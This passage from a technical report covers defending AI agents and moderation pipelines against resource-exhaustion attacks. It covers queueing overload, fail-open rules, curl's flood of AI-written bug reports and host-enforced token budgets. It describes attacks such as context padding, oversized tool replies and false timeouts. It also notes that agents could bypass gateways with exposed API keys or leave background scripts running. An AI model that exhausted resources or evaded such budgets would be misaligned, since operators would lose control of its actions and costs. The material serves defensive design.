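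Coinbase's isolated portfolio and promised limits help protect the customer's money, as does approval of each order. But none of them caps the tokens that the assistant uses while it reads and reasons, which the customer or the model's provider pays for separately. Approval also adds delay. A customer who takes 15 seconds to pick up the phone will miss the 10-second offer even if the agent decides in 2 seconds. A customer who receives fifty proposals in an hour may also stop reading them.

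## Keeping monitoring and moderation working under overload

Spam filters, fraud monitors and moderation teams can't ignore items when they run out of time, the way a trading agent can usually ignore an offer. Their job is to examine what other people send, and any item they skip still has to be let through or blocked. They also tend to be busiest when they matter most, for instance during a break-in or on the biggest shopping day of the year.

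### Where a backlog forms

Most of these systems work in stages. A low-compute filter, made of fixed rules and small classifiers, checks everything and decides the obvious cases. A language model reviews the cases the filter can't decide, and people decide those that are too uncertain or too serious to leave to the model.

Suppose a social network receives 100 posts a second. The filter decides 92 of them and passes the other 8 to a model that can check 10 a second. The model sends one in 200 of the posts it checks to human reviewers, or 144 an hour. Six reviewers who each decide 30 an hour can handle 180, so the model and the reviewers are both busy 80% of the time.

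A backlog forms at any stage that receives more work than it can clear. If someone posts a lot of borderline material and the model starts escalating one post in 100, the team receives 288 posts an hour and falls behind by 108 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 864 posts are waiting, nearly five hours' work for all six people. Buying more model capacity would not help, because the model's workload has not increased.

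### What a few slow items do

The model can fall behind without receiving a single extra post. An ordinary post takes it a tenth of a second. If 5% of posts take ten times as long, the average time per post is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145 seconds,

and the model clears about 6.9 posts a second. Eight still arrive, so the backlog grows by 1.1 a second, or nearly 4,000 an hour. A count of incoming posts would show nothing unusual. The human team would even have a quieter day, with 124 cases an hour instead of 144, because fewer posts get through the model. Research has found that hostile input can overload model-based checks themselves, and OffSeq's *Empirical Analysis* warns that surges in an AI security agent's token use can delay the detection of threats.

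Waits become long well before the backlog starts to grow without limit. If posts arrive at random and the model takes them one at a time, the average wait before review begins is

*W* = *λ* × E[*S*²] / (2 × (1 − *ρ*)).

Here *λ* is the number of arrivals per second, *S* is the time one post takes, E[*S*²] is the average of its square, and *ρ* is the utilisation, the share of time the model is busy. The remaining share, 1 − *ρ*, is the spare time the model needs to shorten the queue. It falls from 0.2 at 80% utilisation to 0.02 at 98%, and that change alone makes the wait ten times longer. Slow posts also increase the numerator, and because the formula squares the time, a one-second post counts a hundred times as much as a tenth-of-a-second one.

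With 8 arrivals a second throughout, the formula gives these results:

| Share of slow posts | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.2 seconds |
| 1% | 87% | 0.6 seconds |
| 2% | 94% | 2.1 seconds |
| 2.5% | 98% | 7.0 seconds |
| 5% | 116% | Grows without limit |

The tipping point is a little under 2.8%. Reviewers' idle time, a fifth of the total, gives them time to handle the slow posts, although a manager who sees it may want to cut capacity.

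Spare capacity also determines how fast the system recovers. After an hour in which 5% of posts are slow, the model has about ten minutes of backlogged work. Normal traffic leaves only a fifth of the model's time free, so catching up takes about 48 minutes.

Overload does more harm when verdicts have deadlines. If a verdict is useless after two seconds and the reviewer works through the queue in order, about 13 seconds of overload will make nearly every verdict late, so the reviewer works at full capacity but achieves almost nothing. The host should discard any check whose deadline passes while it is still in the queue.

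### What to do with an unfinished check

An operator can set a time limit for each item. If the model stops checking any post after 0.3 seconds, its average time falls to 0.11 seconds and it can process 9.1 posts a second, which is enough to keep up. But about 1,440 posts an hour then have no verdict, and the operator needs a rule for them. The system can let them through (fail open), block them (fail closed), delay them until it has time to check them, or use a check that needs less compute. An attacker who can cause the overload could benefit from any of these.

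| Rule | Spam filter | Payment-fraud monitor | Security alert system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Phishing messages reach staff | Stolen cards work | An intruder acts while nobody is looking |
| Fail closed | A company loses its customers' mail | A rival shop can't sell | The company locks out its own staff |
| Delay | A bank's fraud warning arrives too late | Buyers give up | An intruder gains time |
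| Cheaper check | A message passes that only the full check would catch | Many small frauds stay under the rule's limit | A technique that the rules don't list goes unnoticed |

Delay suits email best because sending servers normally keep trying for days when the receiving server is busy. A short hold does no harm except to messages that expire quickly, such as login codes. The filter could release those after a check that takes less compute, if it can verify the sender's identity.

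When a fraud monitor has only two seconds to answer, delaying a payment usually amounts to refusing it. Suppose a shop earns $20 on a $100 sale and loses the full $100 if the payment is fraudulent. On an ordinary day, one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Approving 1,000 payments unchecked then earns $19,980 and loses $100, so failing open (approving payments without a check) looks better than refusing them. But if an attacker causes the overload in order to use stolen cards, 30% of the unchecked payments might be fraudulent, and approving 1,000 of them would earn $14,000 and lose $30,000. Failing open loses money once more than one payment in six is fraudulent, so a shop that bases its overload rule on ordinary data may choose the wrong rule for an attack.

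As a compromise, the shop could approve unchecked payments only up to $50 each. If 1,440 an hour go unchecked, it could still lose up to $72,000 an hour. The shop could also stop approving unchecked payments once they total $5,000 in an hour. That limits the fraud, but an attacker who uses up the $5,000 can then make the shop refuse honest customers.

For a security alert system, failing open means letting activity continue while nobody examines it. Bro, the intrusion detector mentioned earlier, in effect failed open when it dropped most of its traffic. Failing closed might mean disconnecting a machine until someone has looked at it, so an attacker who can trigger alerts on every server could shut the company down. The system should probably store all events for later review and hold back only a few dangerous actions, such as a bulk export of customer records. Late review still helps because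 an intruder may stay in a network for weeks.

The cheaper check has to work when the model doesn't, so it shouldn't depend on the same provider account. In October 2026, cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on managing token use. *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agencies advise organisations to allocate tokens to mission-critical uses first and to prepare for running out.

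Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and online platforms, decides an eligible case in the user's favour by default if the platform doesn't supply the content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) notes that platforms fail to do so in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. The rule seems fair because the platform holds the evidence, but it also lets a user whose account was rightly suspended win if the platform doesn't respond, although the decision doesn't bind the platform.

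### The flood of bug reports at curl

The open-source project curl has documented in unusual detail how security reports overloaded its reviewers. Its software transfers data over the internet and runs on phones, cars and servers, with perhaps 30 billion installations. A small team checks every report of a security flaw, and since 2025 language models have made these reports very easy to write.

At first many of the reports were false. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes how curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried to deter them. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return with a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports, and the number of reports dropped substantially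 for a while.

The next wave of reports was accurate and harder to handle. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that false reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, but that every report is now hundreds of lines long. By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). A better filter against false reports would do little to reduce this workload, because the team still has to deal with the true ones.

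Each report takes the team hours or days to assess, according to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), slides from October. He quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times the price of the scan. A company that scans its own software can skip the minor findings, but a project that receives findings from strangers can't tell which are minor until somebody has reviewed them.

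The team then tried delaying reports by closing its reporting form for all of July 2026, except to customers with support contracts. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that no emergency came up and that the maintainers recovered, though he couldn't yet say whether attackers had gained anything. The backlog he feared did not appear either. The team received seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of which described a new, low-severity vulnerability, according to *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

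This suggests that some of the reports people would have sent in July never came, so closing a queue doesn't always make it longer when it reopens. But the relief was temporary. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (2026) describes a stretch of about ten new reports a day. If each took four hours, they would occupy five people full time. Closing for a month also isn't an option for a payment system.

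Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and keeps only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions as below the serious levels. He expects the change to spread the work over more people, but not to reduce the work per report. The drawback is that attackers can read about minor flaws slightly earlier. curl couldn't realistically refuse minor reports altogether, because reporters can appeal and another body can then register the flaw.

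The project also reduced the number of proposed code changes each contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. In its disclosure policy, curl now asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting a long machine-written explanation.

A limit on the number of messages would not have caught everything. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a single automated email in November that claimed 45 vulnerabilities. It came from Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join. The team confirmed five of the vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Stenberg writes that the fix suggested for the wrong one would have created the vulnerability the report warned of. A tired reviewer who trusted the other 44 reports might have accepted that fix.

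The Linux kernel project has also changed how it handles security reports. Its security team has found that several researchers often use AI to find the same flaw on the same day, so keeping a report private protects nobody. Fixes for such flaws now go through the public process, while the instructions for triggering them stay private. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, adds that the maintainers will not process reports that don't name the exact version affected, and that they expect a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the flaw.

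These rules are filters that take little effort to apply and move work to the sender. Producing a reproducer no longer takes the sender much effort, since Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". But a reproducer still helps the reviewer, who can run it in minutes and give the report the lowest priority if it doesn't work.

Overload can also reduce review capacity by leading reviewers to cut back or leave. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer gave up part of the job because of the volume of poor AI-written patches and the shortage of people to read them. In the queue example, losing one of the six human reviewers raises the team's utilisation from 80% to 96%, which makes another reviewer more likely to leave.

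None of these floods seems to have been an attack. Most of the recent senders were reporting real defects that the maintainers wanted to know about.

### Complaints to online platforms

Online platforms receive complaints on a far larger scale. For years, copyright owners have hired firms whose software searches the web and sends removal requests in bulk, and Google alone has received requests to remove billions of web addresses from its search results. Most of these senders are trying to enforce rights they hold, but the same methods would work for someone who wanted to overwhelm a moderation team or get a rival's posts removed. This abuse is hard to measure because platforms publish the number of complaints they receive but not how many were automated and sent in bad faith.

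Ignoring complaints during a flood would hurt many people with a good case. Szczepanski (2026), in *DSA*, cites European Commission figures showing that platforms have reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions since 2024 after users appealed. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases, and that platforms lost 52% of the resolved disputes. That figure is weak evidence about the average complaint, because people with strong cases are more likely to go to a dispute body and some of the losses may be defaults.

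The reversals also show that falling back to a simpler check can create more work for human reviewers later. Suppose an overloaded platform switches to a strict filter that removes 100,000 posts, 5% of them wrongly. If a fifth of the 5,000 affected users appeal, the human team gets 1,000 new cases. The six reviewers in the earlier example would need about five and a half hours to clear them at their combined rate of 180 an hour.

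### Article 23 and honest heavy reporters

Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to suspend, for a reasonable period and after a warning, the processing of notices and complaints from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The wording is "shall suspend" in the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, so this is a duty, although people often describe it as a power. A parallel duty covers users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Small companies are generally exempt.

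The platform has to judge each case separately. It must consider at least how many unfounded notices the sender submitted in a given period, what share of the sender's notices were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, if it can tell, what the sender intended. A notice is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any real analysis. An honest mistake on a difficult point of law should therefore not count.

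The share of unfounded notices matters because people who report a lot can exceed an absolute limit even if they are rarely wrong. Suppose a group that tracks online fraud sends 10,000 notices a year, and 200 of them (2%) are manifestly unfounded because its software sometimes picks up the wrong page. Someone who wants to silence a critic sends 50 notices, all of them baseless. A rule that suspends anyone with more than 100 unfounded notices would suspend the group but not the harasser, while a limit of 20% on the share would suspend only the harasser.

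But the harasser can get around a fixed limit on the share of unfounded notices by adding 450 valid ones about obvious spam, which brings that share down to 10%. The platform would then have to rely on how serious the misuse is and what the sender seems to intend, and both take a person's time to assess.

Article 23 is of little use in the first hours of a flood, because somebody has to read enough notices to show a pattern and the platform has to warn the sender before suspending them. A suspended sender may also return under another name, as curl's reporters did. Before a suspension, the platform can put a sender's notices in a slower queue without refusing them, although this would also delay urgent notices from an honest fraud tracker.

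The Act protects some heavy reporters in advance by letting national regulators recognise expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", whose notices platforms must prioritise. Other heavy reporters depend on the platform's judgement. For them, checking a random sample of notices is fairer than counting errors and takes much less work than reading every notice. In a sample of 100, the fraud-tracking group would have about two unfounded notices, and the reviewer could see that both came from the same software fault and ask the group to fix it.

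## Setting budgets for tokens, money and delegated work

A budget takes effect from the first request and applies to every sender, whereas a platform can suspend an abusive sender only after somebody has noticed a pattern and issued a warning. The earlier worst-case formula gives the most a task could cost under an agent's current settings. To set a budget, the operator starts with the amount it is willing to lose and works back to the settings.

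### Reserving and settling

An operator can set up a budget in five steps:

1. Measure what normal tasks use, separately for each kind of task.
2. Choose a ceiling above that.
3. Before each call, work out the most it could cost and reserve that amount.
4. After the call, deduct the actual cost and return the rest to the budget.
5. Refuse any call whose worst case exceeds what remains.

A hotel does much the same when it blocks a deposit on a guest's card and later charges the actual bill.

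Suppose normal supplier checks use between 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, and the data firm sets the ceiling at 50,000. One check has used 38,000, so 12,000 remain. The next call will read 9,000 tokens and may write up to 2,000, so the host reserves 11,000 and sends the call. The model writes only 500. The host deducts 9,500 and returns 1,500 to the budget, which leaves 2,500. Another call would read more than 9,000 tokens, so the host refuses it, and the check ends at 47,500.

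If the output limit had been 4,000 tokens, the host would have needed to reserve 13,000. It would have refused the call, although the call would have used only 9,500. A ceiling therefore has to be somewhat higher than the total a normal task uses. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, calculate the budget a completed task needed as the largest value, across all its calls, of

tokens already used + full reservation for the next call.

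With the higher output limit, this comes to 51,000 for the supplier check, although the check uses only 47,500. An operator who records both this figure and the total for normal runs is less likely to stop honest work at its last call.

The bill for a token budget depends on how many tokens are read and how many are written. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, 50,000 tokens could cost from 15 to 75 cents. A dollar budget follows the same steps and suits agents that use several models or buy other services.

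To reserve the right amount, an operator needs to know the size of a call before sending it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, found that a cautious estimate from the length of the text reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting with the provider's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was almost exact but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. That delay is acceptable for a nightly report but not for a fraud monitor that has two seconds to answer. Khan also warns that with some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek R1, the provider bills for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover, so the operator also needs the provider's separate limit on reasoning.

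Two calls that start at the same moment can each use 11,000 tokens when only 12,000 remain, because both check the balance before either one's use is recorded. To prevent this, the host must check the balance and reserve the tokens in one step that no other call can interrupt. In Khan's tests with parallel workers, all 30 trials without a lock to enforce this went over budget, compared with none of the 30 trials with one.

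Timeouts can also cause double spending, because a call that seems to have failed may still be running. If the host returns the 11,000 reserved tokens, the agent can spend them on a second attempt while the provider also bills for the first. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that dividing budgets correctly between agents doesn't prevent this. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that releases a reservation only when it is certain the call never started. If the outcome stays unclear, the runtime charges the full reservation. (This is not the Zhang of Zhang and colleagues.)

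### Why the host has to enforce the limit

Like the trading limits discussed earlier, a budget has to be outside the agent's control, or hostile text may lead the agent to raise it. Models estimate their spending poorly even without an attacker. For *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, as they worked on puzzles, web research, software repairs and warehouse planning. They then replayed each run and asked the same model, step by step, how much more it would need. In all 20 combinations of model and task set, the estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last fifth.

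These estimates can still save money. Stopping a run when the model labeled its task impossible cut token use in failed runs by 28% to 64%, but also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. However, these agents were not under attack, and an attack that makes useless work look like progress would probably make the estimates less accurate.

Some providers tell the model how many tokens it has left. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that gives Claude a token allowance for a whole task, so that it can summarise its findings before the allowance runs out. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, says such a budget is advisory and doesn't enforce a hard cap. The countdown is useful alongside the host's own limit because the user then gets a partial report instead of nothing.

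### Where common limits fall short

A limit on output tokens resets with each call. A cap on turns limits the number of calls but not their size. The agent that read 990,000 tokens in 20 calls would have read 230,000 in the same 20 calls if each tool reply had been 1,000 tokens instead of 5,000.

Khan tested spending limits on a retry loop with a budget of about half a cent. Turn caps in three common frameworks let spending reach as much as 1,395% of that budget. That is less than a dime, and the percentage is large partly because the budget was so small, but a turn cap would ignore the size of calls under a larger budget too. Programs that tracked dollars did better, but they checked the total only after each call, so one call could still exceed the budget. An agent with a cent left could still make a call that reads 97,000 tokens and costs 29 cents.

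A monthly spending alert usually comes too late. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a press report about two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until the team received an invoice for $47,000. A monthly cap that blocks further spending would have limited the bill, but one runaway task could then use up the cap and stop every other agent in the company.

Khan also collected 63 reports of budget overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. The largest loss was about $2,150. Maintainers often fixed the fault within a day or two, but in every case at least one user had already lost money. This is partly because users rarely report an overrun that a limit prevented. The reports are evidence that the problem recurs in many projects, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

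### Budgets for delegated work

If every new agent receives a fresh budget, an agent can increase its allowance by delegating. At 50,000 tokens per run, the tree of 85 runs described earlier could use 4.25 million tokens. A helper's budget therefore has to come out of the budget of the agent that calls it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) recommends ceilings that the infrastructure sets at the start of a session, that no agent can negotiate, and that can only shrink as work passes down the chain.

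Suppose a coordinator starts with 200,000 tokens. It gives three workers 50,000 each and keeps 50,000 for planning and for reading their reports. The host also holds a shared recovery pool of 20,000 tokens, which any of the four can use after a failure and nobody can refill. The whole task can therefore use at most 220,000 tokens, however often the workers retry or delegate.

A worker that starts with 50,000 tokens and gives two helpers 15,000 each keeps 20,000, so the total stays the same. A worker that fails after using 45,000 tokens restarts with the remaining 5,000, plus whatever it can get from the pool. At the prices above, the whole job costs at most $3.30, or at most 66 cents if all the tokens are input.

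The general rule is that an agent's own use plus the budgets it gives away can't exceed its own budget:

own use + sum of helpers' budgets ≤ agent's budget.

An agent with no helpers can't exceed its budget, because the host refuses any call that would exceed it. If all of an agent's helpers stay within their budgets, the agent and its helpers together stay within the agent's budget. Applying this level by level proves the limit for the whole tree. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives the formal proof and notes that the limit holds whether the system retries, replans, skips or aborts a step, since every attempt draws on the same budget.

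A small programming error can let an agent increase its own budget by delegating work. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent's, but an early version accepted negative amounts. A parent with 50,000 tokens that gave a helper −10,000 would have ended up with 60,000. The next version fixed this.

*L3M* (2026) treats a helper's allowance as a loan from its parent agent. The parent can't lend more than it has left, and the loan returns to it when the helper retires. In any such scheme, the host must return only the unspent part, or the parent could keep lending tokens that have already been spent.

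Zhang's *Agent libOS* charges each use to the acting agent and to every agent above it. The helpers' limits could then add up to more than the parent's, because the parent's limit would still cap their combined use. This would leave fewer tokens reserved for helpers that don't need them, but one helper could use so much that nothing is left for the others. Giving each helper a separate allowance is safer if any of them reads text from strangers.

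None of this applies to a partner company's agent, which runs on a host the operator doesn't control. The operator can treat the partner's work as a purchase, setting a maximum price and limiting how much of the reply its own agents will read.

### Experiments without an attacker

Ye and Tan published an early version of these rules in January 2026. Their *agent contract* specifies what an agent receives, what it must deliver, which tools it may use, how much it may consume, how long it may run, what counts as success and what ends the job. Under their *conservation rule*, the agents' combined use of each resource can't exceed the system's budget for it. The system typically holds back 10% to 15% of the budget for unexpected needs, and agents that finish early return their unused share to a common pool.

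Four experiments used versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it. When limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, the pair used 3,461 tokens on average and solved 37 problems. With no token limit and up to six rounds, the pair used 34,606 tokens on average and solved 42. The difference in problems solved could be due to chance, but the tighter limits could also have reduced the number solved.

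The average of 3,461 tokens is far below the 50,000-token ceiling, so the ceiling itself probably had little effect. The saving more likely came from the tighter cap on rounds and from prompts that included the agents' remaining budget. The runs without limits had a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens, so a few runaway cases must account for much of their average.

The second experiment tested the conservation rule on 50 research topics, each handled by a researcher, an analyst and a reporter. The allocated budgets never added up to more than the total, but one agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 before the system stopped it. Ye and Tan explain that their system can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can't stop a single large call from exceeding the budget. Reserving the maximum number of tokens a call could use before it starts would prevent most of these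 overruns.

The other two experiments tested how limits affect results. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with eight seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 30 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%. On 24 exercises in crisis communication, agents with limits used 23% fewer tokens and produced work of similar quality. One agent without limits kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

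### One-time allowances and a recovery pool

Chen and colleagues designed the system they published in November 2026 specifically to counter resource exhaustion. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight and refund the fare difference.

With a **fixed task graph**, the host defines the subtasks before the agent starts: find the booking, change the flight and pay the refund. For each one, the host specifies the permitted tools, what has to happen first and how to check the result. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones, so hostile text can't make it create a fourth subtask with its own budget.

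The host uses earlier normal runs to estimate what a subtask needs. When the subtask becomes available, the host grants it a one-time allowance equal to the larger of that estimate and the reservation for its first call, plus 2%. The agent can't get a second allowance by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask.

**Accounting at a gateway.** Every call to a model or tool passes through a gateway, which reserves the most the call could use, sends the call, records its actual use, releases the rest, and checks the result before the agent sees it. The tokens in the ledger always add up to the overall cap. With a cap of 200,000, there might be 60,000 used, 10,000 reserved for a call in progress, 30,000 in the accounts of open subtasks, 80,000 not yet allotted and 20,000 in the recovery pool. If the call uses 7,000 tokens, the amount used rises to 67,000, and the other 3,000 return to the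 open accounts, which then hold 33,000.

**Independent checks on completion.** The host starts the refund only after confirming in the airline's own records that the flight has changed. The agent's report or a "completed" reply from a tool isn't enough. The host passes on a short set of facts instead of the whole conversation, so padding from one subtask doesn't lengthen the input to the next.

**The recovery pool cannot be refilled.** The host sets aside 10% of the cap for subtasks that run out of tokens, get stuck or fail temporarily. All subtasks share this pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts. Before a retry, the host checks what has already happened so that it doesn't pay the same refund twice. The worst case stays at 200,000 because the pool is part of the cap, not added to it as in the coordinator example.

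Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, most of them in customer service, with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They compared it with an agent that had the same task graph but no budgets, checks or recovery. When there was no attack, the protection added little overhead overall. Qwen completed 76% of tasks either way and used 0.2% more tokens with protection. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 83% to 86%, and it used 1.4% fewer tokens. On telecom tasks, though, token use rose by 9.1% for Qwen and 4.6% for DeepSeek. Qwen's success rate on retail tasks also fell from 69% to 64%, a difference of two tasks out of 39.

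The table gives the Qwen results for the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without protection | Tokens with protection | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One oversized tool reply | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The system was very effective against an oversized reply, but a simple limit on the size of tool replies might have achieved much of that saving. The gateway includes such a limit, and the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the budgets. Against false errors the system saved only 5%, though this attack was mild, with at most four errors per task, and added little overhead. Against persistent padding, it saved 23% of the tokens but reduced task completion from 57% to 43%. The attacks were also scripted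 and didn't adapt to the defence.

Across all strengths of each attack, Qwen completed 21% to 31% of tasks without the recovery pool and 55% to 64% with it. A strict budget alone would thus have turned most of these attacks on cost into failed tasks. Recovery used less than 40% of the pool, so a larger pool would probably not have helped much.

### If the host or the task doesn't fit the model

The guarantee holds only if every model call goes through the gateway. An agent that has a command line and can read the company's API key could call the provider directly, and the ledger wouldn't record the call. The operator therefore has to keep the keys in the gateway, where the agent can't read them. The provider must also respect the output limit and report usage correctly. If a call costs more than its reservation, the gateway stops the run, but the company still owes the provider for the call.

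The ledger counts only model tokens. Chen and colleagues limit other resources separately, with at most 400 tool calls and 35 minutes per task. A background script that an agent leaves running on its own machine could go uncounted, so the operator also needs to stop such scripts when the task ends.

The requirement to know tasks in advance is harder to meet. A program can check the record left by a flight change, but it can't check whether agent B has followed the instruction to "explain anything odd". The data firm could make each supplier a subtask that ends when B has stored the official record, and set a separate fixed allowance for the explanation. It could then verify the look-ups but not the explanation. In open-ended research, the agent discovers the subtasks as it works, so the host loses the one-time allowances and the checks on progress, but it can still enforce an overall cap.

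### Limits on what stays in the context

Zhang and colleagues developed a defence that doesn't need a task graph. Before putting a tool reply into the next call, the host checks four limits. The middle of their three settings has these values:

| Limit | Middle setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens per call, 50,000 per session |
| Growth since the previous call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first input if the growth exceeds 2,000 |
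| Tool use | 5 turns with tool calls in a row, 3 calls per turn, 15 calls in total |
| Cost | $0.10 |

In a replay of 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped all of them at every setting. The growth limit usually acted first, often by the second turn. Without it, most kinds of attack continued for another two to four turns and used roughly 4 to 15 times the resources before another limit stopped them.

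A recorded attack can't adapt to a limit, so the team also constructed seven sequences, most designed to stay below particular thresholds. The middle setting stopped these too. Each cost no more than $0.105, which is slightly over the $0.10 limit because the host checks the cost after a call. The limits also worked in live sessions, where on one system they blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 short, honest tasks finish.

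The limits interrupted long honest tasks much more often. The growth limit raised only 2 false alarms in 1,050 normal runs, but the cap on consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps. Agent B's twenty searches would exceed the limits on both tool use and cost. When the researchers relaxed the cap on tool turns for sessions whose context was growing normally, it no longer interrupted any of the 60 workflows, but the cost limit still stopped seven. Few operators could therefore use these settings unchanged, but they are a starting point for measurement.

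The team also compared three ways for the host to handle old tool replies: keep them in full, replace them with a marker, or compress them into short lists of facts by a fixed rule, without another model call. They ran 12 tasks with each method on two providers, once with tool replies that repeated the earlier facts and once with replies that didn't.

When the replies repeated the facts, keeping the full history raised the mean cost by 21% to 36% compared with deleting or compressing earlier replies. When the agent needed the earlier replies, it completed only 2 of the 12 tasks on each provider with deletion. With compression, it completed 10 on one provider and 11 on the other, about as many as with the full history.

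Compression is clearly the best of the three here, but the tasks suited it. Each had three steps and involved work such as adding numbers or sorting a list, so the host could identify which facts mattered. A legal opinion or an email from a supplier would be much harder to summarise with a fixed rule, which might drop the one sentence that the agent needs later. Compression also saved only around a hundredth of a cent per session, though the savings should grow in longer sessions.

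### Honest tasks that cost far more than average

The main objection to ceilings is that some legitimate tasks need far more tokens than usual. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that two runs of the same coding task could differ by a factor of 30 in token use, and that models predicted their own use poorly. Suppose a typical task uses 20,000 tokens, but 2% of honest tasks need 300,000. If a company handles 1,000 honest tasks a day, a ceiling of 100,000 would cut off 20 of them. Raising the ceiling to 300,000 would let those tasks finish, but it would also let every hostile task use 15 times the typical amount.

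One response is *staged approval*, in which each task starts with a modest budget and needs approval to exceed it. In this example, about 20 honest tasks a day would need approval, and one staff member could review them in an hour at three minutes each. *Concordat* lets a model request an approval step but leaves the decision to a function that the application controls. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts an agent's remaining token use as it works, which would help the reviewer decide. Staged approval works badly at night or under tight deadlines, and an attacker could trigger requests to overload the reviewer.

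The operator can also set ceilings by type of task, so that a difficult software repair gets a higher one than a simple look-up. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that one 11-cent trial run of a coding task predicted what the task would cost with other instructions and reasoning settings. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. This helps with planning, but a single run gives little information about rare, very expensive ones.

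The rule that Chen and colleagues use to set a ceiling aims to cover 95% of tasks and requires at least 19 examples of each task type. It treats a failed task as having unlimited demand, so if more than about 5% of normal runs fail, it gives no usable figure. Leaving out the failures gives a usable figure but may make the ceiling too low, since hard tasks are more likely both to fail and to need a large budget. The host should assign the task type from fixed facts, such as which form the customer used, because an attacker who can choose the type will pick the one with the highest ceiling.

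The most promising approach is to release more money only for verified progress. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 24 long workflows under two budgets. One was a flat $0.10. The other started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer. The host checked the milestones itself. Thirteen workflows finished under the flat budget and 22 under the rising one.

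The rising budget also allowed up to 60% more spending, so this result doesn't show that checking progress helped. The flat budget interrupted nine workflows, each after nine of the ten milestones, so a flat budget of $0.16 might have done just as well. A fair test would set the same maximum for both budgets and include attacks. The rising budget's likely advantage is that an agent stuck in a useless loop never reaches the next milestone, so it loses $0.10 instead of $0.16.

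An attacker can get around this by letting the work advance while padding every step, so the operator should plan for every task to reach the highest amount on the schedule. If 10,000 tasks a day can each reach $0.16, and the host reserves the cost of every call in advance, the worst day costs $1,600.

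## Setting rate limits and keeping agents from using up each other's capacity

A thousand tasks can stay within their budgets and still exhaust an account's quota if they run in the same minute, so an operator also needs rate limits. The most common kind caps the number of requests, which works badly when one request can use a thousand times as much capacity as another.

Suppose the data firm allows each customer 60 requests a minute. One customer sends 60 look-ups of 500 tokens each, a total of 30,000 tokens, which cost 9 cents at $3 per million. Another sends 60 investigations of 500,000 tokens each, a total of 30 million tokens, which cost $90. The firm could hold the second customer to a million tokens a minute by lowering everyone's limit to two requests, but then the first could make only two look-ups a minute.

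A limit on requests can also waste capacity. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* that a client who has reached the limit has to wait even when the machines are idle.

### Token buckets

A *token bucket* can limit how much agents consume rather than how many requests they send. Its "tokens" are permits, not pieces of text, but an operator can let one permit stand for one model token. The bucket refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each request removes permits according to how much it consumes, and waits if there are too few.

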